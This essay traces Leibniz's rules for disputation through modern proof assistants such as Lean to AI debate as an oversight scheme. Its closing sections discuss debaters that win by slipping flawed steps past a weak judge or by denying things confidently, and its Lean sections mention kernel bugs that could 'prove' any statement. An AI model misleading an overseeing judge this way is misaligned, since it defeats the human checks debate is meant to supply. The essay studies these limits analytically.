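4. **Errors show in the signs, so that the judge need not understand the subject.** Couturat sees a further advantage in this, which is that judges who ignore the content can't let it make up for a gap in the logic. The condition fails when the notation omits something important. If an engineer adds a load in pounds to a load in kilograms and writes down only the figures, the sum looks perfect. Only someone who knows where the figures came from can object. Once the engineer writes the units beside the figures, any reader can see that they don't match.

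5. **The test covers every step, or the claimant cannot foresee it.** An auditor who has time for only one month's receipts, and who always picks January, will find that the January receipts are in order. The auditor would do better to draw the month by lot after the firm has closed its books. Even then, a single false receipt would escape eleven times out of twelve.

6. **Checking costs far less than finding the answer.** A judge can easily check a claim that some of a hundred large numbers add up to exactly one billion, once someone lists the right ones. But someone who claims that no selection does may have nothing short to show. Nobody knows a kind of evidence for such claims that is always brief and easy to check. The judge could try every selection, and each step would be simple addition, but the search would never finish.

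## How did Leibniz want people to argue when they could not calculate?

Ordinary quarrels meet few of the conditions for checking a calculation. Leibniz spent much of his life among such quarrels, as a lawyer, a diplomat and a Lutheran who hoped to reunite the Protestant and Catholic churches. He had rules for these too, many of them taken from the universities' formal disputations, which he mocked as endless in the story about Casaubon.

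Leibniz objected to how people conducted disputations, but he admired the syllogism they relied on. Couturat quotes him calling it one of the most beautiful inventions of the human mind, with a kind of infallibility for people who know how and have the opportunity to use it.

### The opponent proves and the respondent denies

In a formal disputation, a respondent defended a thesis and an opponent attacked it. Leibniz explains their duties in the preliminary discourse to his *Theodicy* (1710), where he argues against the French philosopher Pierre Bayle. Bayle held that Christian mysteries such as the Trinity are above reason, so a believer who debates them by reason alone will always lose. Leibniz replied that Bayle had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The believer is the respondent and does not have to explain the doctrine. The opponent claims to have a proof that the doctrine is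 false, and has to produce it.

The respondent can deny a premise, deny that the conclusion follows, or ask what a term means. They can also draw a distinction, granting a premise in one sense but denying it in the sense the argument needs. If the respondent denies a premise, the opponent must prove it with another syllogism, whose premises the respondent may also deny. The opponent wins if the respondent has nothing left to deny, and otherwise the thesis stands. Leibniz compares the respondent to a besieged commander behind defences that the attacker has to destroy.

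In an appendix to the *Theodicy*, Leibniz states an objection to his own view as a syllogism: whoever does not choose the best lacks power, knowledge or goodness; God did not choose the best in creating this world; therefore God lacks one of the three. Leibniz denies the second premise, then gives the syllogism an opponent would use to try to prove it, based on the evil in the world.

A respondent doesn't need to know much to play this part. Leibniz writes that for the purpose of doubting, "the more ignorant I am the more shall I be justified".

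Leibniz had defended the same burden of proof at eighteen, in a disputation of December 1664. Marcelo Dascal, in *Leibniz’s two-pronged dialectic*, describes the two rules Leibniz compared. One requires whoever affirms a thesis to prove it, and the other requires the opponent to prove the objections. Leibniz preferred the second when in doubt, because a respondent has only agreed to defend the thesis against objections. The first rule also invites a quarrel about wording, because the same thesis can be put as an affirmation ("the soul is immortal") or a denial ("the soul does not die"), and the disputants would have to settle which it was before they could begin.

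Leibniz made an exception for courts. Philosophers can leave a question open, but a court that gives no decision harms one of the parties. He therefore wanted the burden of proof to fall on whichever side could best meet it, and to pass to the other side if the first one failed. For example, a borrower who says he has repaid a loan can produce a receipt more easily than the lender can prove that no money arrived.

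### A dispute in three rounds

In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz recalls a clever acquaintance who brought him an argument that a line cannot be divided forever. The acquaintance imagined cutting a line from B to A in half at C, then cutting the remaining part, CA, in half at D, then DA in half at E, and so on. The pieces BC, CD, DE and the rest make up the whole line, and since the line stops at A, the acquaintance argued, there must be a last piece. But that piece is also a line, so it could be cut in two and would not be the last.

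Leibniz tells the story in a few sentences. Written out as syllogisms, the dispute could take three rounds:

1. Whatever leads to an absurdity is impossible. The endless division of a line leads to an absurdity. Therefore the endless division of a line is impossible. *The respondent grants the first premise and denies the second.*
2. Any division that goes on for ever and also has a last piece leads to an absurdity. The endless division of a line goes on for ever and also has a last piece. Therefore the endless division of a line leads to an absurdity. *The respondent again grants the first premise and denies the second, because there is no last piece.*
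3. Any series of pieces that makes up a line with an end has a last piece. The pieces BC, CD, DE and so on make up a line with an end. Therefore they have a last piece. *The respondent grants the second premise and denies the first.*

The opponent now has to prove the first premise of the third syllogism, and cannot. If the line is a metre long, the pieces measure half a metre, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each piece stops short of A, and the next covers half of the remaining distance, so there is no last piece. The respondent could also have drawn a distinction by saying that the line comes to an end in the sense of having a last point, A, but not in the sense of having a last piece. Leibniz reports that his friend saw the mistake himself when he tried to prove the step formally.

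In the original version, the false assumption was easy to miss because it was in a clause beginning with "since". By the third round it is a premise of its own, and anyone can see that the objection depends on it. But the procedure doesn't show that the premise is false. Someone who thinks it obvious that whatever has an end has a last piece will side with the opponent. A stubborn respondent could also go on denying things for ever. Leibniz lets the respondent demand a proof of anything that seems even slightly doubtful, but he doesn't say who decides when a doubt has become unreasonable.

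A respondent who survives a dispute has shown only that this opponent failed to refute the thesis. That was enough for Leibniz in the case of the mysteries, since he agreed that nobody could demonstrate them, but someone who wanted to know whether a bridge was safe would need more.

### Thirteen syllogisms with Papin

In 1696, Leibniz wrote a long letter on the value of logic to Gabriel Wagner, a German philosopher who thought little of the subject. One of his examples was a scientific dispute he had carried on in syllogisms. Couturat identifies his opponent as the French physicist Denis Papin, and the topic as the force of moving bodies. Papin sided with Descartes's followers, who measured force by multiplying a body's quantity of matter by its speed. Leibniz multiplied the quantity of matter by the square of the speed, so that doubling the speed would quadruple the force rather than double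 it.

According to Couturat's account of the letter, the two men had not even understood each other before they turned to syllogisms. They went as far as the twelfth or thirteenth, and then agreed.

It is less clear what they agreed on. Couturat also lists a synopsis of the controversy in Papin's handwriting, on which Leibniz noted that it did not describe the state of the controversy or the reasons on both sides accurately enough. If they had settled the question, they could probably have agreed on a summary of it. Perhaps the syllogisms only showed them where they differed, which would still have been progress. Physicists now use both quantities, the first as momentum and half of the second as kinetic energy. Part of the dispute was therefore about which quantity should be called "force", and a syllogism can reveal that kind of disagreement but can't resolve it.

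### The judge of controversies

Under Bayle's rule for disputations, a side loses if nobody can understand its answers. Leibniz objected that someone would have to ask the audience whether they had understood, and that the audience would often be divided.

Theologians used the phrase "judge of controversies" for the authority that should decide disputes about faith. Leibniz gave this title to different things at different times. In a short commentary from around 1670, he gave it to the text of Scripture for doctrines necessary for salvation. As Dascal explains, Leibniz saw at once that people can accept the same words and still disagree about their meaning. Christians agree that Jesus said "This is my body" but not on whether he meant it literally. Leibniz suggested that they should believe the sentence in whatever sense is the true one, lean towards the literal sense, and admit that they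 may be mistaken. He thought many Christians already did this.

By 1686 Leibniz was giving the title to the universal characteristic, but only for natural matters. People could not use it to judge revealed matters, because these involve mysteries, and a mystery whose terms could be completely analysed would no longer be a mystery.

In 1680 Leibniz proposed a method that left the verdict to the reader. He described it in an account of a conversation with his sceptical employer, Duke Johann Friedrich of Hanover. A writer would present a religious controversy so fairly that no reader could tell which party the writer favoured. The writer would set out all the relevant arguments of both sides, briefly and in order, without ruling on them. A reader would then need only common sense to reach a judgement. Leibniz didn't expect the writers to be unusually fair-minded, but he thought the form of the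 task would make them moderate whether they liked it or not.

He tried something similar in his *Examination of the Christian Religion*, which he wrote anonymously, as if he had just arrived from a new world and belonged to no sect. He did state his own conclusions, some of which suited the Catholics and others the Protestants. Dascal considers the experiment a success because the Catholic theologians who discovered the text were so pleased with it that they wondered whether Leibniz had secretly converted. This is odd evidence of neutrality, since those readers suspected the author was on their side.

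### The balance of reasons

Leibniz often compared judging to weighing. Dascal's chapter *The Balance of Reason* opens with a passage in which Leibniz imagines a balance on which the arguments for and against a case could be "weighed precisely". He says this art of weighing would be worth more than the science of making gold.

Leibniz said that weighed reasons incline without necessitating, meaning that they support a conclusion but don't guarantee it. The conclusion of a valid syllogism still follows however many premises you add, but a new reason can overturn a conclusion reached by weighing. Courts depend on conclusions that can be overturned. They presume that an accused person is innocent until somebody produces good enough evidence of guilt. Dascal calls presumption a weaker kind of inference than proof, but one that a legal system seems unable to do without.

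Leibniz hoped that people could sometimes work out the weights. In a plan for a German scientific society, which Couturat summarises, he argued that people could settle for the most probable conclusion because probability can itself be demonstrated. In the *New Essays*, he called for a new kind of logic to deal with degrees of probability.

If two people disagree about whether eleven or twelve is the likelier total with two dice, they can settle it by calculation, as Leibniz wanted. They can list all 36 possible throws and see that two make eleven and only one makes twelve, so eleven is twice as likely. Leibniz treated the two totals as equally likely in a letter of 1714, but he could have caught the mistake by listing the throws. Nobody has a list like that for judging the testimony of a witness who bears a grudge, or for choosing between two interpretations of an ambiguous verse.

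Leibniz still tried formal reasoning on difficult material. In 1669 he wrote a set of political demonstrations about whom the Poles should choose as their king, but they did not choose the candidate he supported.

### Couturat's reading and Dascal's

Couturat presents the end of disputes as one of the chief uses Leibniz saw for his calculus. Leibniz put the promise to end disputes into the titles of his projects, and wrote that the sects would never fall silent until people reduced complex reasoning to simple calculation. He also claimed that the method could discover whatever reason could, even the reason of angels. If probability can be demonstrated as well, people would eventually calculate much of what they now weigh. On this reading, the rules for arguing in words look like a stopgap until then.

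Dascal thinks that Leibniz had two kinds of rationality and needed both. The "hard" kind takes its standards from logic and mathematics and aims at certainty. The "soft" kind deals with matters where people can be reasonable without proof. Part of Dascal's evidence comes from the passages where Leibniz promotes his calculus. In one of them, Leibniz sets aside questions of agreement about words, in addition to his usual proviso about the given facts. These exceptions are large, since many disputes are mostly about facts or words.

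Dascal's better evidence is what Leibniz did. Dascal knows of no attempt by Leibniz, even a fragmentary one, to apply the calculus to an actual controversy, although Leibniz called this one of his top priorities. Leibniz did use presumptions, neutral reports and conciliation throughout his career. Dascal also relies on a 1669 volume in which Leibniz reprinted three of his legal disputations. One is a chain of 160 definitions and 375 theorems about conditional contracts, and another includes the discussion of who bears the burden of proof. Dascal takes the order of the three, and even the type sizes on the title page, as a sign that Leibniz did not rank the formal method above the others, but typography is weak evidence for this. In the third disputation, on cases that perplex the courts, Leibniz argues that the law alone can decide all of them, which fits Couturat's reading better than Dascal's.

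Other scholars dispute the division. Dascal reports that Heinrich Schepers thinks Leibniz recognised only one rationality, the hard one, and used it differently in different settings.

Dascal is more convincing about Leibniz's practice, and Couturat about his hopes. The image of the balance doesn't settle which of them is right. Dascal seems right that most reasons have no exact weight that stays the same across contexts. But Leibniz wished for a balance that weighed precisely, and by writing "if we had" he admitted that he didn't have one.

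### Disputation and AI debate

AI debate is closer to these disputations than to the calculation with pens and abaci. Bob denies one of Alice's sub-claims, Alice supports it with smaller ones, and in recursive forms of debate this continues until the judge can settle a single small point. The judge does not need to master the subject, just as the reader of Leibniz's neutral report did not need to be a theologian. Debate reverses the tasks of a disputation, in which the attacker builds the argument and the defender chooses which premise to deny. Alice builds an argument for her own answer, and Bob, the attacker, chooses which sub-claim to deny. In both disputation and debate, the burden falls on whoever claims to have a proof.

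University disputants often wanted to win too, but Leibniz hoped that good form would restrain them and that they would end by understanding each other, as he and Papin supposedly had. AI debate is not designed with that hope, since training rewards the debaters only for winning. The verdicts also shape how the debaters argue in future. A reader who misjudged Leibniz's neutral report would be wrong about one controversy, and the theologians would go on arguing as before. But if the judge in an AI debate keeps mistaking confident denials for good ones, training will produce debaters who deny things confidently.

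## Which disputes has formal checking settled, and what did it leave open?

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, are the closest anyone has come to the infallible judge of controversies that Leibniz wanted. They have permanently settled some disputes, but others have continued almost unchanged because the people involved disagreed about something the programs don't check.

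### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while he was at Microsoft. To have Lean check a theorem, someone must write both the statement and the proof in Lean's language. Every term in the statement also needs a definition. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

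A small example is the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean defines the natural numbers as 0 and everything reachable from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number. So 2 is the number after the number after 0, and adding 2 means taking the next number twice. Once Lean unfolds these definitions, the two sides of the equation are the same expression, which completes the proof. Serious proofs contain enormous numbers of steps this small, and nobody writes them all out. Instead, a user types a short command such as `simp`, which searches for a proof of the step at hand. An AI now often types these commands.

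The search can be unreliable because everything it finds goes to the kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". The design relies on the difference Leibniz noticed between judging a demonstration and devising one.

### What readers still have to trust

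Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean wrongly accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel never inspected one expression in a certain kind of definition. The old nanoda did inspect it, but a different bug stopped it from detecting the fault. Anyone who knew how to exploit the two bugs could have "proved" any statement.

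In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compared using one to towing a spare car that then also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search using AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

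Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof doesn't quite settle whether con-leche is consistent, because the official Lean kernel checked it and it assumes that set theory is consistent. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different histories. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

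A perfect kernel could still enforce a bad logic, but for Lean's logic this risk is well understood. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with standard set theory plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove any exist. It proves that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic on such questions. Users can add their own axioms, but Lean will print the axioms behind any theorem.

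It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless author might write that for every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that

`p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the part on the left is true, so is the part on the right". This version can be proved in one line by letting p and q both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the left side is false, and a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The proof is valid, so the kernel will accept it. Replacing the arrow with another ∧ gives Goldbach's actual conjecture.

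The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. The Goldbach mistake is more dangerous because the misstated version is true.

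In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny made seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven passed every automated check, including a check by a second kernel, and only reading the definitions exposed them.

A reader can catch the misplaced arrow in a few seconds, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check to know what the theorem means. They include the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no pattern, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He says that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If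 a definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been missing a real one, and the theorem would have been false. But this reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard discusses 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more.

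### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a great deal of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who said after four years that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. The journal published the proof even though the referees could not fully certify it, because they had no way to check all the computing and had run out of energy.

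Nobody had found a mistake, so Hales had no objection to answer. He started a project to write out the entire proof for two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project finished in 2014 and took, he estimates, about 20 work-years. The finished proof was about 500,000 lines long.

This is the sort of dispute that suits a proof assistant best. Everyone accepted the axioms and wanted to know whether a very long argument contained a slip. The formal statement is also short enough to check by hand. It concerns spheres of radius 1 whose centres are at least 2 apart, and gives a limit on how many centres can lie within a distance r of a fixed point:

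πr³/√18 + cr²

Here c is a constant that may depend on the arrangement but not on r. The second term allows for spheres near the edge and becomes negligible compared with the first as r grows, because r² grows more slowly than r³. Each sphere has a volume of 4π/3, and the large ball has a volume of 4πr³/3. So the spheres can fill at most π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent, which is Kepler's figure.

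AI has since made this kind of work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its system had written in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Gödel's ontological argument

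Leibniz thought Descartes's argument for God's existence had a gap, because Descartes had not shown that God was possible. In notes from 1970, Gödel tried to fill that gap. He defined God as a being with every positive property, and took it as an axiom that necessary existence is a positive property. From this and a few other axioms, he concluded that God necessarily exists.

In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo began to analyse Gödel's ontological argument by computer. The conclusion follows from the axioms in a version by the logician Dana Scott. But an automated prover found that Gödel's own version contradicts itself, which no one seems to have noticed in more than forty years. Gödel calls a property an essence of a thing if it entails every property the thing has. He left out the requirement, included in Scott's version, that the thing also have that property. A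 property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, so it counts as an essence of everything. Gödel also says that a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. A necessary being would therefore require something that is different from itself, yet the axioms imply that a necessary being is possible.

The controversy between C. Anthony Anderson and Petr Hájek arose because Gödel's axioms also imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been otherwise. Anderson changed the axioms to avoid this. Hájek argued that some of the new axioms were superfluous, and several papers followed about which ones the argument needs.

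An axiom is superfluous if the others imply it, and a computer can help check this. A prover can look for a derivation, while another program looks for an imaginary world, or set of worlds, in which the other axioms hold and this one fails. If either program succeeds, the question is settled. The answer may depend on whether "everything" covers the same individuals in every possible world, so Benzmüller and colleagues tested the rival versions under both readings.

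These results don't settle whether necessary existence is a positive property, so an atheist can accept all of them and still reject the axiom that it is. Even the advantage of Anderson's version is a matter of opinion. A follower of Spinoza, who thought that nothing could have been otherwise, might prefer the axioms Anderson wanted to repair. Leibniz had the same problem with "every pious person is happy".

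### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a long proof of the abc conjecture. For whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture compares c with d, the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than d. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where d is 6. The conjecture says that large exceptions are rare: for any ε greater than 0, however small, c is greater than d^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

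Mochizuki's proof depends on a theory of his own that very few people have mastered. Three months after the proof's release, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that an argument isn't a proof until it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the claimant's job. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto and afterwards said it had a serious gap at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory.

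Two groups, one of them Mochizuki's own, are now trying to put the disputed part into Lean. His April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), sets out five stages, the first of which is to derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. His group was still early in that stage, and its "skeletal" code was not yet detailed enough to release. Mochizuki regards the logic as simple and already correct, so he is less interested in verification than in using Lean to produce a record of the argument that critics cannot misread. He says mathematicians refuse to study the theory until they see a clear summary, but cannot follow a summary until they have studied the theory.

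His skeletal code leads to 3.12 from an intermediate statement he calls 3.11.5, which does not appear in the original papers. If the contested idea is part of 3.11.5, Lean can confirm that step without settling the dispute. His group was still working on the code that leads from 3.11 to 3.11.5.

The other effort, Project LANA at ZEN University in Japan, has tried to stay neutral. ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) announces the project's interim report of July 2026. Many of the project's members still find the step from 3.11 to 3.12 unclear. In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of quantity are "tautologically equivalent". The project is suspending judgement because its members can't tell whether the gap is in the proof or only in their understanding.

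Lean has not yet settled any part of the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Before Lean can check a step, somebody has to write the step down precisely, and the two sides have been unable to do that together since 2018. If an AI proved the conjecture by another route, that would show that it is true, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

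The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up, together with a version in Lean. The proof allows a carefully chosen, smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as if somebody were stirring it.

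Most mathematicians had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force acting on it. The official wording of the problem rules out such a force only in proofs that flows stay smooth, so a proof of blowup may use one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof therefore seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Lean could not settle that question, because the formal statement matched the official problem, which did not quite match what people had wanted to know.

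On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster removed the difficulty themselves, releasing a proof that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. The proof was written with heavy use of AI and checked in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the two mathematicians used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

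The dispute over credit continues. Hours before OpenAI's announcement in September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released proofs of forced blowup for several related equations. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported Buckmaster's accusation that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this then unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa also deserve credit, since Tao (2026), in a post on the day of the announcements, traced the approach to them.

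A Lean file can help show who finished first. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it. But Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about where an idea came from, and Lean can't settle that because it accepts a correct proof whether or not it was copied. Someone would need messages, usage logs and truthful witnesses.

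### What a Lean certificate is worth in 2026

Many mathematicians now believe a theorem largely because Lean has checked it. In November 2026 a startup announced that AI had proved a conjecture made in 2009 by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no great advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already read and understood it. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

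It is hard to say how much the second reason matters. If the certificate is sound and the statement is the right one, the experts' approval adds nothing to the case for the theorem. But someone had to check that it was the right statement, and people who have followed the whole argument are well placed to notice if it isn't.

Experts also read proofs to find out why a theorem is true. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of equations. The proof came with a Lean version and a write-up that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz described as not especially readable. She spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and then gave a three-hour lecture on what she called her mental map of it. She identified the main new idea,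 which is a way of encoding information, and some smaller tricks that could be useful elsewhere.

Fortnow is less sure that people will keep reading proofs. In *Why read proofs anymore?* (2026), a dialogue with his co-blogger Bill Gasarch, he says he leaves correctness to Lean and that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques. He adds that anyone who wants to prove a related result can ask ChatGPT to adapt the old proof. Gasarch says he reads proofs for his own enlightenment, much as he reads history.

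Tao treats the two kinds of acceptance separately. In his November post, he lists three new results in order of how well people have "digested" them, although all three have Lean proofs. The best digested, on a simpler model of fluids, has a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof has a paper that is readable in principle but still needs proper writing. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis comes last. An AI model produced it entirely in Lean, and it runs to 17 million lines. Nobody will read all of it, but the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, at least, can be stated in a few lines using definitions that were in Mathlib long before the proof. A reader can therefore check what the proof establishes much more easily than they could for the classification of finite simple groups.

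Some of Lean's leading users want the formalisers to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to put everything into Lean as quickly as possible, and think that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard expects OpenAI's Lean proofs to pass the tests he recommends, the first of which is to compare each formal statement with the theorem in the paper. As of mid-November, many of the statements had not yet been compared.

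## How does a debate let a weak judge decide a long computation?

Lean can check every line of a very long proof, but a human judge doesn't have time to, and some computations are too long for any machine to repeat. In the theory of AI debate, the judge can still reach the right verdict by checking one small step, if two strong opponents choose it.

### One path through the tree

Suppose a club can meet only if either the chair or the deputy comes and either the secretary or the treasurer comes. Alice says the meeting can't go ahead, and Bob says it can. The judge could phone all four people, but instead asks Alice which pair will be missing. She says that neither the secretary nor the treasurer is coming. Bob replies that the treasurer is coming, so the judge phones only the treasurer. Bob wins if the treasurer is coming, and otherwise Alice wins.

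One call is enough if both sides choose well. If the meeting can't go ahead, at least one pair is missing, and Alice wins by naming it, because anyone Bob picks from that pair will say no. If the meeting can go ahead, each pair includes someone who is coming, so Bob can pick a person who will say yes whichever pair Alice names. But if the chair and the deputy are both ill and Alice names the other pair by mistake, the treasurer will truthfully say yes, and the judge will wrongly conclude that the meeting can go ahead.

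With twenty such choices in a row, there are 2^20 possible debates, or about a million, and the judge sees one of them. Irving and colleagues picture the possible debates as a tree. Fully justifying the right answer would take the whole tree, but a single path is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

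We can find out who ought to win by labelling each finished debate, at the ends of the tree, with the judge's verdict, and then working backwards. If Alice speaks next, she is winning if at least one of her possible statements leads to a position she wins. If Bob speaks next, she is winning only if all of Bob's possible statements lead to one. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described computing machines that work by these two rules, and noted their use in deciding which player of a game has a winning strategy.

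### Modest memory, unlimited time

The judge in the 2018 proof is a procedure, H, that runs in polynomial time. A judge who answers questions alone can settle the problems in P. If Alice may first offer a piece of evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, Alice's answer is right exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and a value of 1 means the judge rules for Alice. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the line means Alice can make a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players settles every problem in PSPACE.

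PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be enormous because a computer can reuse memory. A 100-bit counter takes up hardly any memory, but a machine that added one to it a billion times a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through all its values.

Counting primes is a problem of this kind. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, give a small example in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. With Alice as the liar, the debate could go like this:

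1. Alice says that five of the nine are in the range up to 10, and the other four are between 11 and 20.
2. Bob disputes the five.
3. Alice says that three of the five are in the range up to 5, and the other two are between 6 and 10.
4. Bob disputes the two.

The judge now looks at the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds that only 7 is prime. Alice's subtotals must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. If the debate covers all the numbers with up to 100 binary digits, about 100 halvings narrow it to a single number, and a computer can quickly test whether that number is prime. Counting all the primes in that range would take about a quadrillion steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite.

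The same approach works for any computation that needs only modest memory. Alice states what the memory holds halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice does the same for the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The memory must be small enough for the judge to read Alice's descriptions. Limiting the memory also keeps the debate short. A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 2^100 possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and loop forever. Any computation that finishes therefore takes at most about 2^100 steps, and about 100 halvings are enough to reach a single step.

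Debates of this kind can't settle anything outside PSPACE. A single machine could explore the tree one branch at a time, wiping its memory after each, so it would never need to store more than one path. Chandra and colleagues proved both halves of this result for their machines decades before anyone proposed AI debate. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a Computational Complexity blog post, summarizes the result as "Space is just alternating time."

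### What the proof takes for granted

The 2018 proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. To win by halving, an honest debater may have to know what a machine's memory holds after 2^99 steps, which no real AI system could work out by running the machine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this its main criticism of the original model. The proof doesn't show whether an honest debater still wins when both sides have limited computing power.

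The proof also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. After many exchanges, the judge might have to decide whether a conclusion about "free functors" follows from three premises about functors, without knowing what a functor is. Leibniz would have approved, since the judge only has to check the argument's form. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks logical.

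*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that training may fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists and the judge is perfect. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

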